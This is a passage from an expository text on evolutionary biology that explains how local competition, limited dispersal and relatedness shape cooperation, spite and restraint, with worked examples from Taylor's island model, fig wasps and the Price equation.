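*Cooperation and the scale of competition in humans* (2006), by West and colleagues, extends the game to players who compete with their partners for the same resources. If partners compete only with each other, only the difference between their payoffs matters. This difference is zero whether both help or neither does, so mutual help no longer has an advantage. Helping always reduces a player's lead by 4, the cost plus the partner's benefit.

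Intermediate degrees of spite are also possible. *How to study the evolution of parametrized games?* (2024) describes a model by Morgan and Steglitz in which a player's success is its own payoff minus a fraction β of its partner's, where β is the "degree of spite". For strangers in pairs, the weight derived above gives β = s/(2 − s), so half-local competition (s = 1/2) gives β = 1/3.

Repeated play is the usual solution to the dilemma. A player who helps in the first round and then copies its partner's last move, a strategy called tit-for-tat, withdraws its help from a partner who refuses. Suppose partners play m rounds on average and never know which will be the last. Two such players gain 2m each. One who always refuses gains 3 in the first round and nothing afterwards, while its partner loses 1, so the pair's average gain is 1. If a share s of the refuser's competition is within the pair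 and the rest is with players who help each other, its rivals gain s + 2m(1 − s) on average. Tit-for-tat resists refusers if this is more than 3:

| Share of competition within the pair | Rounds needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 11 |
| 0.99 | 101 |
| 1 | no number is enough |

Repetition supports cooperation because a player who refuses to help now loses the benefits of later cooperation. If only beating one's partner counts, there are no such benefits. Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper (2010), in *Pure Saddle Points and Symmetric Relative Payoff Games*, show that a game in which two players care only about the difference between their payoffs is always zero-sum, so whatever one gains the other loses. In the prisoner's dilemma, neither player can get ahead of a careful opponent, and mutual help also leaves them level. Withdrawing help therefore does not punish a player who refuses,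 and the refuser keeps the lead of 4 gained in the first round however long the game lasts.

This result holds strictly only for pairs. If three individuals compete only with each other and two of them exchange help, each of the two gains 2 and the third gains nothing. The group's average rises by 1.33, so each helper is 0.67 above it. Reciprocity can therefore survive fully local competition if there is a third party to outcompete. West and colleagues conclude that people are most likely to cooperate when they meet repeatedly in small groups but compete for resources with many others. They tested this prediction with people playing for cash prizes.

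### How local competition is in practice

Competition is seldom fully local. Among strangers, selection favours harm only if the victims lose more than N/s − 1 times what the attacker gives up, where N is group size and s is the share of competition that is local. For a pair, this threshold is 1 if competition is fully local, 3 if half of it is, and 19 if a tenth is. In a group of ten without kin recognition, the thresholds are 9, 19 and 99. Partly local competition will therefore rarely make strangers spiteful, but it easily reduces their already limited restraint. Five strangers should show a restraint of 0.11 if half their competition is local, compared with 0.20 if it is all global.

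Gardner and West accept that spite needs special circumstances. Attacking should barely reduce the attacker's own reproduction, competition should be mostly local, and attackers should be able to tell relatives from others. Social insects often meet the first condition, since workers that rarely reproduce lose little by attacking. In some parasitic wasps, a mother lays one male and one female egg in a host insect, and each egg divides into many identical larvae. Some larvae, mostly female, develop early, give up their own reproduction and kill siblings of the opposite sex. Food in the host limits how many larvae can grow up, so competition among them is intense and local. Biologists had already described these behaviours when Gardner and West interpreted them as spite, so the fit is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

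### Competition among those who do not help

So far, local competition has only worked against helping. Doncaster, Jackson and Watson (2013), in *Competitive environments sustain costly altruism with negligible assortment of interactions*, argue that competition can also favour it, because individuals that refuse to help must compete with each other too. The usual form of Hamilton's rule assumes that two non-helpers who meet lose nothing, but Doncaster and colleagues give each of them a cost d. If both retreat from the conflict, each bears the cost of its own behaviour, and helping spreads if ρb + d > c. If they push each other out, as when animals intrude on each other's territories, each bears the cost of the other's behaviour, and helping spreads if ρ(b + d) > c.

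In one of their examples, a shared good brings each partner 0.4 but leaves its producer with a net loss of 0.2. Without d, producers need a correlation above 0.5, which is higher than that between full siblings. If non-helpers retreat from each other at a cost of 0.15, a correlation above 0.125 is enough, and at a cost of 0.2, any positive correlation is enough. If they push each other out at a cost of 0.15, the threshold is 0.36.

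However, these numbers don't contradict Hamilton's rule, in which the cost is the difference between helping and not helping. If a non-helper loses 0.15, a helper who loses 0.2 is only 0.05 worse off, and 0.05 divided by 0.4 is 0.125. Doncaster and colleagues agree that a model could subtract the effect of competition in this way and keep the conventional rule. They prefer not to, because they doubt that biologists can separate the cost of helping from the cost of competition in real animals. Their claim that correlation matters less than theorists believed therefore depends partly on how they define cost, and partly on the factual claim that refusing to help often has a large cost under crowded conditions.

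The argument also depends on the scale of competition, because if two non-helpers compete only with each other, both lose d and neither falls behind. So d favours helping only if the two also compete with others who have avoided the cost. If d is greater than a helper's net loss, helpers can persist without any correlation, but Doncaster and colleagues no longer call this altruism. They compare it to a parasite living off its host, because the relationship persists through what the recipient extracts.

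Doncaster and colleagues' evidence is indirect. African wild dogs hunt and breed in groups, and larger groups increase individual fitness more where competitors are more numerous, as the argument predicts. But better hunting in large groups could have the same effect, and Doncaster and colleagues knew of no study that had measured how the cost of not helping changes the correlation that helpers need.

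## Limited dispersal: when relatives are also rivals

In Frank's formula for restraint, the behavioural correlation r and the scale of competition s are independent, but in many species both depend on how far offspring move from their birthplace. If offspring stay close, r and s both rise. Hamilton expected helping to evolve easily in populations whose members move little, which biologists call viscous, but that depends on whether the rise in r has a larger effect than the rise in s.

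Great tits show how kin accumulate when animals move little. *The Genetic Consequences of Dispersal and Immigration* (2025) reports that in one wild population, birds that bred close together were genetically more similar than birds that bred far apart. Most of this pattern came from parents, offspring and full siblings that bred in the same neighbourhood, and it faded when the researchers excluded close kin. Similarity within 500 metres was higher when they located birds by birthplace than by breeding site, so relatives move apart a little before they breed. Such data help to estimate r but are of little use for estimating s, because they don't show which birds lose a territory to which others.

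### Taylor's island model

Taylor (1992), in *Altruism in viscous populations*, derived both quantities from a single migration rate, m. His population consists of a very large number of patches, each with places for N breeding females. In the simplest version, females reproduce without mating and their daughters are genetically identical to them. Each generation has four steps:

1. The females on a patch interact. A helper gives up c offspring and creates b offspring for the patch as a whole. Every female on the patch, the helper included, gets b/N of them.
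2. Each female has many offspring and dies.
3. Each offspring moves to a distant patch, where it has no relatives, with probability m. Otherwise it stays.
4. On every patch, natives and immigrants compete for the N places.

To find r, pick two offspring born on the same patch. With probability 1/N they have the same mother and are identical. Otherwise they have different mothers. Both mothers were born on the patch with probability (1 − m)², and in that case they are as similar as any two offspring born there, which is r. If either mother was an immigrant, the similarity is zero. Once r has settled at a constant value,

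r = 1/N + (N − 1)/N × (1 − m)² × r

and solving for r gives

**r = 1/[N − (N − 1)(1 − m)²]**

The scale of competition follows from the same migration rate. An extra offspring stays on its patch with probability 1 − m, and the rival that it displaces there is a native with probability 1 − m. Therefore

**s = (1 − m)²**

We can now put both into the formula for effective relatedness, R = r(1 − s)/(1 − rs). Writing s for (1 − m)² in the equation for r and multiplying by N gives Nr = 1 + (N − 1)rs. Moving Nrs to the left turns this into Nr(1 − s) = 1 − rs, and dividing by N(1 − rs) gives

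**R = r(1 − s)/(1 − rs) = 1/N**

The migration rate has dropped out. For patches with ten breeders, the values are as follows:

| Migration rate m | r | s | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.81 | 0.10 |
| 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.10 |

In the model of the commons, restraint equals R, so ten users of a patch show a restraint of 0.1 whether they are unrelated or, at a migration rate of 1%, nearly identical genetically.

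#### What cancels what

Taylor's own calculation counts the offspring that an act of helping creates and destroys, and multiplies each by its relatedness to the helper. Suppose there are ten breeders, and a helper gives up 1 offspring to create 10. The 9 additional offspring displace others from the patch:

| | m = 1 | m = 0.5 | m = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten offspring created (10r) | +1.00 | +1.29 | +3.69 |
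| One own offspring given up | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Native relatives displaced (9rs) | 0 | −0.29 | −2.69 |
| Balance | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When offspring disperse less, the extra offspring produced by helping are more closely related to the helper, but so are the offspring they displace. The gains and losses balance at every migration rate because the benefit here is exactly ten times the cost. Helping spreads if the benefit is larger than this and dies out if it is smaller.

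The condition b/N > c means that the helper's own share of the benefit must exceed what it gives up, so helping would be worthwhile even among strangers. Altruism in the strict sense, where the helper ends up with fewer offspring than if it had not helped, can't evolve among the breeders in this model.

Taylor built the model to explain a simulation by David Sloan Wilson and two colleagues. In the simulation, breeding females lived on a grid and their offspring could settle only near them. Neighbours became closely related, as expected, but clusters of altruists couldn't send their surplus offspring to other parts of the grid, and neighbouring selfish individuals easily invaded the clusters. Altruism spread only if helpers themselves gained more than they lost by helping, whatever the dispersal rate.

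#### How general the result is

The cancellation also occurs with sexual reproduction. Taylor obtained the same condition for species in which both sexes have two copies of each gene, and for ants, bees and wasps, in which males have only one. Kanwal and Gardner (2022), in *Population viscosity promotes altruism under density-dependent dispersal*, found that the condition also holds if some migrants die on the way, because these deaths only lower the proportion of immigrants among the competitors.

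In *Inclusive fitness in a homogeneous environment*, Taylor (1992) extended the result to other spatial arrangements and traced the idea back further. Hamilton had credited his point about siblings that share a limited supply to a 1924 paper by J. B. S. Haldane. In 1971 Hamilton added that a population without long-range migration or expansion from thriving areas "is rather hostile to altruism". Grafen and Archetti (2008) later analysed any population of fixed total size in which all individuals are in equivalent positions. They explained the balance by comparing how far the effects of help reach with how far the resulting crowding reaches.

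Exact cancellation is more fragile. Whitlock and Van Dyken (2011), in *Altruism in viscous populations revisited*, point out that Taylor's derivation uses N both for the number of females that share the benefit and for the number that determines how often two offspring have the same mother. If a few females produce most of the offspring, the second number, the effective size, is smaller than the first.

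Suppose ten females breed on a patch, but their success varies so much by chance that two offspring share a mother as often as if only five females bred equally. Counting offspring as Taylor did, altruism can evolve only if the benefit exceeds 10 times the cost when all offspring migrate, 8.2 times when half do, and 6 times when a tenth do. Limited dispersal then favours altruism, but much less than relatedness alone would suggest. At m = 0.1, r is 0.51, so a benefit of about twice the cost would seem to be enough if we ignored local competition. Whitlock and Van Dyken consider unequal success normal in nature, so they expect competition to cancel most of the advantage of relatedness but seldom all of it.

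### Fighting among male fig wasps

In many fig wasp species, males are wingless and never leave the fig where they grew up. West, Pen and Griffin (*Cooperation and Competition between Relatives*) treat this as fully local competition (s = 1), since any mating one male gives up goes to another male in the same fig. The males' effective relatedness is then zero, even if many are brothers.

If competition is fully local, how much males fight should depend on how much a male gains by winning any one female, and relatedness should make no difference. Males should therefore fight less where a fig contains hundreds of females, because one mating isn't worth losing a leg. This prediction differs from Hamilton's 1979 suggestion that males fight less in species where rivals are more closely related.

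West, Griffin, Herre and two others tested both predictions in 2001 on 25 wasp species from seven Malaysian species of fig. They collected figs that were almost ripe, let the wasps emerge, and scored every male for injuries on a scale from 0 to 8. A lost antenna counted as half a point and a lost head as 8. Across species, the average score ranged from 0.05 to 5.5, and the proportion of severely injured males from under 1% to 48%. The average number of females that developed in a fig ranged from 1.7 to 574.5.

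They estimated relatedness from the proportion of sons, which is lower when few mothers share a fig. They also had to allow for common ancestry. Pollinating wasps tend to have large broods and closely related males that don't fight, whereas many non-pollinating wasps have small broods and violent males, so a simple comparison of species might only reflect the difference between these two lineages. They therefore used DNA to reconstruct the family tree and compared related species or groups of species with each other, which gave 16 independent comparisons:

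| | Variation explained by relatedness | Variation explained by number of females |
|---|---|---|
| Average injury score | 6% (p = 0.33) | 28% (p = 0.03) |
| Proportion severely injured | under 1% (p = 0.84) | 17% (p = 0.10) |

(p is the probability that chance alone would produce a pattern at least this strong.)

Injuries were less severe where there were more females, and relatedness had no detectable effect. When the researchers left out comparisons among pollinators, which never fight in these species, the number of females explained 31% of the variation in severe injury (p = 0.047).

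With only sixteen comparisons, the study could easily have missed a modest effect of relatedness, and poor estimates of relatedness would also have made it appear to have no effect. The researchers had some reason to trust their estimates, since estimates from sex ratios agree with genetic ones in malaria parasites. The same data also revealed the effect of the number of females. But the study tests the extreme case s = 1, not the exact balance of the island model, where r and s change together.

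The comparison also doesn't show what males do when they meet a brother. Cook, Reuter and colleagues list several possibilities in *Fighting in fig wasps*. Brothers may rarely share a fig, males may avoid fighting their brothers, or males may kill their brothers because they can't recognise them or because competition for mates is so intense. Only direct genetic tests of the males in a fig can distinguish between these.

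Evidence from other species is patchier. Platt and Bever cite an experiment on bruchid beetle larvae, which compete for food inside a seed. Relatedness didn't reduce aggression there either. In meerkats and several birds, helpers don't work harder for closer relatives, and West and colleagues suggested in the 2001 study that competition between kin might be the reason. But they conceded that in each case helping might simply benefit the helpers themselves.

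Sex ratios provide a better test of s. If some males leave the fig after mating there and compete elsewhere, competition among males is less local, so a mother has less reason to limit the number of her sons. West and colleagues report that species in which some males leave produce more sons than species in which all males stay, when the number of mothers per fig is the same. They also describe a counterpart of Taylor's result, in which the best sex ratio doesn't depend on how far daughters disperse, and propose testing it by letting populations of a parasitic wasp, *Nasonia vitripennis*, evolve under different dispersal rates.

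### Life cycles that escape the cancellation

In Taylor's model, breeders help each other to have more offspring, and all breeders die after one season. Each offspring leaves independently, with the same probability on every patch, and each patch holds at most N breeders. Changing any of these assumptions can allow relatedness to change without a matching change in competition.

#### Help among offspring before they leave

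Taylor noted that timing matters. Suppose each of ten mothers has five offspring, and the offspring help each other just before some of them disperse. The benefit must still exceed ten times the cost, but it is now spread over 50 individuals. If a young female gives up 1 to create a benefit of 12, she gets back only 12/50 = 0.24. The behaviour still spreads because she and her four identical sisters make up a tenth of the group, so together they receive 1.2, more than the 1 she gave up.

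The migration rate still does not affect the threshold, but the beneficiaries have changed. Among the mothers, the same threshold allows only help that repays the helper. Taylor concluded that altruism should evolve most easily at stages when relatives are together but about to mix with others.

#### Overlapping generations

If some breeders survive to the next season, they share the patch with their own offspring and their relatives' offspring. This raises relatedness, r, without making competition for the vacant places more local. Taylor and A. J. Irwin showed in 2000 that altruism can evolve as a result.

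Suppose half of the ten breeders survive each season and helping increases the number of offspring. By the same accounting, the benefit must be 10 times the cost if all offspring migrate, 8 times if half do, and 7.2 times if a tenth do. In the last case, r is 0.46 instead of 0.37, while s is still 0.81.

However, the advantage depends on whether help gives neighbours more offspring or keeps them alive. If it keeps them alive, each extra survivor holds a place that would otherwise fall vacant and go to a native offspring 90% of the time. The benefit must then be almost 13 times the cost for cooperation to evolve, a stricter condition than in Taylor's model. An extra offspring harms relatives less because it might leave, so it displaces a native only 81% of the time.

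#### Dispersal in groups

Offspring can also leave together, which biologists call budding. Gardner and West modelled budding in *Demography, altruism, and the benefits of budding* because it makes competition less local without reducing kinship. Ten siblings that move as a group still live with each other, but they now compete with strangers for the new site.

Suppose groups in the island model keep the relatedness of 0.37 that comes with a migration rate of 0.1, but enough groups move to lower s from 0.81 to 0.25. Effective relatedness then rises from 0.10 to 0.30, and helping spreads if the benefit exceeds 3.3 times the cost, rather than 10 times. If more individual migration had caused a similar fall in s, relatedness would have dropped to 0.13 and effective relatedness would have stayed at 0.10.

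Gardner and West describe budding as widespread, from early protocells to vertebrates that breed cooperatively. Some ant colonies split and move in groups, and clumps of bacteria can break off from a biofilm and settle elsewhere. In a 2009 review, however, Platt and Bever considered the support for budding's effect on cooperation largely theoretical. Individual dispersal and budding also have different effects in models of the sex ratio. According to *Budding dispersal and the sex ratio*, the rate at which individuals disperse alone doesn't affect the best proportion of sons, but more budding favours a higher proportion of daughters.

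#### Patches that can grow

Help can't increase the number of breeders in a patch with exactly N places. Platt and Bever argue that this is a special case and that the behaviour itself often creates room for more. They add two terms to Hamilton's rule, one for the effect of an individual's own behaviour on the size of its group and one for the effect of its relatives' behaviour. Both are multiplied by the value of a larger group to each member. If a larger group only means more crowding, that value is negative and the terms describe competition between kin. If a larger group means a richer site or more migrants, the value is positive and the terms favour helping.

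Suppose half of the extra offspring that stay on a patch occupy places that the help has created. At a migration rate of 0.1, s then falls from 0.81 to about 0.41. If r stays at 0.37, R rises to 0.26, and the benefit needs to be only 3.9 times the cost.

One example is *Agrobacterium tumefaciens*, a bacterium that infects plants. Cells that carry the Ti plasmid, a ring of DNA, cause plant tissue to make compounds called opines, which only cells with the plasmid can eat. Infecting the plant lowers each cell's fitness, but the opines let the infected site support a larger population of cells with the plasmid. Related male turkeys that court females together are another example. Together they father more offspring than the same number of males courting alone, although the subordinate males father fewer than they would alone.

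Empty sites have a similar effect, because surplus offspring can fill them without displacing anyone. This is why parasites evolved more restraint in Lion and Boots's simulations when hosts died and left gaps.

Platt and Bever conclude from such cases that limited dispersal helps cooperation more often than it hinders it, especially in microbes. Bacteria can often increase their own food supply, whereas birds compete for a fixed number of nest sites. Platt and Bever are arguing partly against biologists who expected competition between kin to prevent cooperation among the nitrogen-fixing bacteria in legume roots. Their argument is plausible, but it rests on examples rather than measurements of s. It also applies only if the help raises the limit on group size. If cooperators merely reach the same limit sooner, as in the example of two colonies that both stop at 1,024 cells, their advantage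 disappears when the patches are full.

#### Dispersal that rises with density

In Taylor's model, offspring leave with the same probability whether or not their patch is crowded. Kanwal and Gardner let this probability evolve in response to local density. Under the rule that evolves, every patch keeps the same number of offspring and the rest leave, as Bernard Crespi and Taylor had found in 1990.

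For example, suppose ten females breed on each patch and half of all migrants die on the way. About 10% of offspring then leave an average patch, so out of 100 survivors, 90 stay. If helping raises the number of survivors on one patch to 120, 90 still stay and 30 leave. The extra offspring therefore don't compete with their relatives at home, and their only disadvantage is that half of them die while migrating.

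Let q be the proportion of migrants that die. Helping among the offspring spreads if the cost is less than (r − q²)/(1 − q²) times the benefit, which for ten breeders gives these values:

| Migrants that die (q) | Offspring that leave | Benefit needed, relative to cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 10 |
| 0.2 | 22% | 4.7 |
| 0.5 | 10% | 2.7 |
| 0.8 | 6% | 2.1 |

If migration is more dangerous, fewer offspring leave and neighbours are more closely related. Since surplus offspring still leave, competition no longer cancels the higher relatedness. Hamilton's original expectation that species that move less should help more therefore holds in this model. Kanwal and Gardner checked the algebra with simulations of 50,000 breeders, in which both dispersal and helping evolved for 20,000 generations. Across 25 combinations of patch size and migration cost, populations with less dispersal had a greater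 potential for altruism.

Many animals do the opposite and are less likely to leave crowded places, perhaps because a crowd is a sign of a good habitat. For these animals, the model predicts less altruism than Taylor's does, because the additional offspring stay and add to the crowding. Kanwal and Gardner knew of no species in which researchers had clearly shown that density affects dispersal and that dispersal in turn affects altruism. They suggested testing this with bacteria, since an experimenter can control how the cells move between cultures.

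The same mechanism affects other traits. *Density-dependent dispersal reduces conflict over the sex ratio* (2024) examines species in which fathers and mothers favour different proportions of sons. If dispersal doesn't depend on density, its rate has almost no effect on what either parent favours. But if offspring are more likely to leave crowded patches, both parents favour more daughters when dispersal is low, and they disagree less. In *The coevolution of cooperation and socially-mediated dispersal*, Prigent and Mullon model offspring whose dispersal depends on how many adults in their group have cooperated.

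#### Keeping offspring at home

Competition between siblings can also favour staying. *The evolution of cooperative breeding in family groups* (2025) models animals such as birds in a full habitat, where offspring from successive seasons compete for the same few vacant territories. An extra offspring that leaves may take a territory that a sibling would have filled, so its mother loses less by letting it stay. In the model, cooperative breeding can evolve even if the offspring that stay neither survive better nor help to raise the brood. Mothers evolve to keep the same number of helpers under a wide range of conditions, which the study calls the constant helper hypothesis.

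The study offers this as a null model to compare with real families. If it is right, the mere presence of grown offspring at a nest isn't evidence that they help. Biologists would have to show that families with helpers raise more young than the same families would without them.

### Open and closed models

These results have led theorists to build two kinds of model. Open models let relatedness take any value, as Frank's formula does with r and s, while closed models calculate it from the life cycle, as Taylor's does. *The coevolution of cooperation and dispersal in social groups* (2008) credits the two terms to Gardner and West.

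The choice between the open and closed models can change a prediction. With ten breeders and a migration rate of 0.5, r is 0.13, s is 0.25 and restraint is 0.10. If a biologist raises r to 0.37 in the open model without changing s, restraint rises to 0.30. But if r rises because fewer offspring migrate, s also rises, to 0.81, and restraint stays at 0.10. In the closed model, ten breeders reach r = 0.5 only when s is 0.89. The open model also allows r = 0.5 with s = 0, but that combination requires something besides limited dispersal, such as budding or kin recognition.

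#### The case for leaving relatedness open

Frank defends the open approach with the history of a problem closely related to helping. In 1977 Hamilton and Robert May asked why so many offspring leave home when leaving is dangerous. In their model each patch holds one breeder, so an offspring that stays competes only with its siblings and can win only if they lose. They found that a proportion 1/(1 + q) of asexual offspring should leave, where q is again the proportion that die on the way, so two-thirds should leave even if half of those that leave die.

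For sexual species, Uzi Motro built a detailed genetic model in the early 1980s and got a different answer from Hamilton and May. He blamed their simplified method. Frank then derived a single formula with r left open, in which the proportion that leaves is (r − q)/(r − q²) if r is greater than q, and otherwise zero. If a fifth of the migrants die (q = 0.2), the results are:

| Competitors on the patch | r | Offspring that leave |
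|---|---|---|
| Identical sisters | 1 | 83% |
| Full siblings | 0.5 | 65% |
| Half-siblings | 0.25 | 24% |

Hamilton and May had assumed that the competitors are full siblings, while Motro had implicitly assumed that mothers mate several times, which makes them half-siblings. Both were right about their own case. The difference was clear from the open formula, but not from comparing the two closed models.

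Frank's second argument is that a biologist who has measured relatedness in several populations can use the formula directly to predict that dispersal is higher where relatedness is higher, without knowing how each population came to have its value. Similarity can also come from sources that a model of dispersal leaves out, such as the choice of similar partners. But he also shows how to calculate r within the model instead of assuming it, following a method that Taylor published in 1988. With ten breeders per patch and q = 0.2, r settles at 0.25 and 22% of offspring leave.

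*Kin Competition Drives the Evolution of Earlier Metamorphosis* (2025) is a recent example of the open approach. A larva that turns into an adult early leaves more food for the larvae around it but reproduces less itself, so early metamorphosis is a form of altruism. In the model, higher relatedness favours earlier metamorphosis. More intense competition among larvae favours later metamorphosis if relatedness is low and earlier metamorphosis if it is high. Because the model leaves relatedness open, the same equations cover sexual and asexual species and many kinds of family. A field test would need to measure both relatedness and competition, because the model doesn't predict which combinations occur in ponds.

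#### The case for deriving it

Supporters of closed models worry that an open model can explain behaviour using conditions that never occur. Levin and West first used an open model of self-copying RNA molecules, treating relatedness as independent of how locally the molecules compete. Slow diffusion raises both relatedness and local competition, so they then closed the model using the island model. They could adjust the rate at which copies drift away, which works like migration, and the survival of the parent molecule, which works like overlapping generations.

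*The evolution of signaling and monitoring in plant–fungal networks* (2025) examines whether a plant under attack would evolve to warn its neighbours through the fungi that connect their roots. In the closed version of the model, seeds that land near the parent grow into neighbours that are both relatives and competitors. In the open version, honest warnings can evolve if the recipients are close relatives of the sender and its competitors are not. According to the study, low dispersal is unlikely to create this situation often, because neighbours close enough to receive a warning are usually close enough to compete. Honest warnings could also evolve if plants directed them at their kin.

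The open version is still useful here because it identifies the condition that biologists would have to find in nature. For this reason, *Transmission, relatedness, and the evolution of cooperative symbionts* (2019) uses the two approaches in turn to study microbes that live in a host and either pass to the host's offspring or spread to other hosts. In the open model, small changes in relatedness matter more than the route of transmission for the parameters chosen as an illustration. But the route also affects relatedness, so the model is then closed to test whether transmission acts mainly through relatedness or directly.

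Cooper, Levin and colleagues (2018) argue in *Modeling relatedness and demography in social evolution* that the choice of model depends on its empirical purpose, and that a more detailed model is not automatically more correct. An experimenter who can set r and s separately, for instance by mixing strains of bacteria, needs the open formula. A field biologist who compares species with different dispersal rates needs the closed one, or estimates of both r and s, because a comparison that measures only relatedness may find no pattern even if kin selection is operating.

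## Kin selection and multilevel selection as accounts of the same balance

In the models so far, restraint depends on how alike the members of a group are and on whom they compete with. Many biologists describe this process as a balance between two levels of selection, an account called multilevel selection. Selection within groups favours individuals that take more than their neighbours, and selection between groups, often called group selection, favours groups whose members hold back. Kin selection instead explains a behaviour by its effects on individuals that tend to carry the same heritable behaviour, and its main result is Hamilton's rule. Biologists have argued since the 1960s over which account is right, and much of the argument is about whether the two differ.

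### The correlation as a share of variation

In Frank's basic model, kin selection and multilevel selection give the same answer because the behavioural correlation r also measures how much groups differ. The proof uses variance and covariance. The variance of a quantity is its average squared deviation from the mean. The covariance of two quantities is the average product of their deviations from their means, and it is positive if they tend to rise and fall together.

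An individual's competitiveness, x, is its group's average, y, plus its own departure from that average. Within each group these departures add up to zero, so the covariance of x and y equals the variance of y. The correlation r is the slope of y on x, which is this covariance divided by the total variance of x:

r = V_b/(V_w + V_b)

Here V_b is the variance between groups and V_w the average variance within them. The stable value z* = 1 − r then becomes

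**z* : 1 − z* = V_w : V_b**

The ratio of competitiveness to restraint equals the ratio of variation within groups to variation between them. When five strangers form a group at random, chance alone puts a fifth of the variation between groups, so the ratio is 0.8 to 0.2. Among five siblings it is 0.4 to 0.6. Here r can be read as relatedness or as the share of variation that lies between groups. Frank regards these as two descriptions of the same thing.

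We can check this with the two groups of ten that have eight and two cooperators. Their shares of cooperators, 0.8 and 0.2, are each 0.3 from the average, so V_b is 0.09. The variance within each group is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so the total variance is 0.25. This gives r = 0.09/0.25 = 0.36, the value we obtained earlier by comparing the groups in which cooperators and non-cooperators live.

### The Price equation

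In 1970 the American geneticist George Price published an equation that splits any change in a population's average trait into two parts. For a population divided into groups, it reads

w̄Δp̄ = Cov(w_g, p_g) + E(w_gΔp_g)

where p_g is the share of cooperators in a group, Δp_g is the change in that share within the group, and w_g is the average number of offspring per member. The bars mark averages over the whole population, and E is an average over groups. The covariance represents selection between groups, and it is positive if groups with more cooperators produce more offspring. The other term represents selection within groups. Frank (2011), in *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection*, describes selection within a group as a bias in what the group passes on to its descendants.

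In the two-group example, each cooperator gives up 1 offspring and creates 5 that its group shares. If the offspring of both groups compete for the same places, the calculation is as follows:

1. The groups average 13.2 and 10.8 offspring per member, and the population averages 12.
2. The more productive group is 1.2 offspring above the average and has 0.3 more cooperators than the average. The other group is below the average by the same amounts. The covariance is therefore 1.2 × 0.3 = 0.36. Dividing by 12 gives 0.030, so selection between groups adds 3.0 percentage points.
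3. Within the groups, the share of cooperators falls from 80% to 78.8% and from 20% to 18.5%. Weighting these changes by 13.2 and 10.8 gives an average of −0.16. Dividing by 12 gives −0.013, so selection within groups removes 1.3 points.

The sum is a gain of 1.7 points, from 50% to 51.7%, which is what we found by counting offspring.

The same calculation works for any benefit b and cost c. A group's average output rises in proportion to its share of cooperators, at the rate b − c, so the between-group term is (b − c)V_b, here 4 × 0.09. Inside a group, a cooperator has c fewer offspring than the others, so the within-group term is −cV_w, here −0.16. Cooperation spreads if

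(b − c)V_b > cV_w

Dividing both sides by the total variance gives (b − c)r > c(1 − r), which simplifies to rb > c. This is Hamilton's rule, so kin selection and group selection analyses must give the same predictions in this case.

The Price equation is an identity, so it holds for any population and any way of dividing it. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025) calls its expansion to several levels "tautologically true". According to Frank, the groups needn't have clear boundaries or last long, and their members needn't interact. A biologist could sort the birds in a forest by the last digit of their ring numbers and get within-group and between-group terms that add up to the right total. Most groupings have no biological meaning, so a between-group term alone is not evidence that groups matter.

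### Hard and soft selection

The calculation above assumes hard selection, in which all offspring compete for the same places. Under soft selection each group fills a fixed number of places, so w_g is the same for both groups and the between-group term is zero. Only the losses within groups remain, so the share of cooperators falls by 1.3 points.

The scale of competition, s, covers the range between these two cases. Frank's condition for helping, r[b − s(b − c)] − c > 0, can take the form

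(1 − s)(b − c)V_b > cV_w

Selection is hard if s is 0 and soft if s is 1. Local competition therefore weakens selection between groups and leaves selection within groups almost unchanged. If half of the places in the example are split equally between the two groups, selection between groups adds 1.5 points instead of 3.0, while selection within groups still removes 1.3. The two effects balance when s is about 0.55, the threshold found earlier.

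In the model of the commons, the ratio of competitiveness to restraint becomes V_w : (1 − s)V_b. This ratio also explains the cancellation in Taylor's island model. With ten breeders per patch, reducing migration from 0.5 to 0.1 raises the share of the variation that lies between patches from 13% to 37%, while 1 − s falls from 0.75 to 0.19, so the ratio stays at 9 : 1. A biologist who measures only genetic differences between groups therefore knows how much variation selection between groups could act on, but not how strong that selection is.

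### Why the methods disagree about soft selection

By the Price equation, soft selection includes no selection between groups, but by contextual analysis it includes some. Lorraine Heisler and John Damuth introduced contextual analysis to evolutionary biology in the 1980s. It uses a regression to estimate how an individual's fitness depends on its own trait and, separately, on the average trait of its group. Group selection is present if the fitness of individuals with the same trait depends on their group's average.

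Suppose each group in the example fills exactly ten places. The average number of places per individual is then:

| | Cooperators | Non-cooperators |
|---|---|---|
| Group with eight cooperators | 0.98 | 1.06 |
| Group with two cooperators | 0.93 | 1.02 |

Both types do better in the more cooperative group, because more of their rivals are cooperators, who are easier to outcompete. The regression therefore gives a positive group effect, even though both groups contribute the same number of offspring.

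Kin selection theory offers another split. *The purpose of adaptation* separates the effect of an individual's own heritable trait on its fitness from the effect of its partners' traits. The table shows how the three methods divide the change in the share of cooperators, in percentage points:

| Method | Component | Hard selection | Soft selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price equation | Between groups | +3.00 | 0 |
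| | Within groups | −1.33 | −1.35 |
| Contextual analysis | Group average | +3.75 | +0.76 |
| | Own trait | −2.08 | −2.10 |
| Kin selection | Other members' traits | +2.71 | +0.55 |
| | Own trait | −1.04 | −1.89 |
| All three | Total | +1.67 | −1.35 |

The two methods give the same totals but different values for "own trait" because a cooperator gets back a tenth of the benefit it creates. Kin selection theory counts that tenth as an effect of the individual's own trait, and contextual analysis counts it as part of the group effect.

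The Price equation has the opposite weakness, because it can attribute change to group selection when groups have no influence. Suppose a trait gives its bearer one more offspring and affects nobody else, and the groups again contain eight and two bearers. The trait spreads by 2.4 points, and the Price equation assigns 0.9 of them to selection between groups because one group contains more bearers. In contextual analysis the group effect is zero. For this reason *The Group-Level Consequences of Sexual Conflict in Multigroup Populations* used contextual analysis to study aggressive mating. It related each male's fitness to his own aggression and to the average aggression in his pool, and counted as group selection only what his own aggression couldn't explain.

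The Price equation therefore defines group selection as differences in output between groups, while contextual analysis defines it as an effect of a group's composition on its members. Martins and Nomura (2026), in *Beyond formal equivalence*, conclude that neither method identifies causes by itself, and that the better choice depends on the process that produced the data. They also point out that contextual analysis is closely related to the formulas of kin selection. If β₁ is the effect of an individual's own trait and β₂ the effect of the group average, the trait spreads if β₁ + rβ₂ > 0. Under hard selection in the example, the left side is −1 + 0.36 × 5 = 0.8, the same calculation as in Hamilton's rule.

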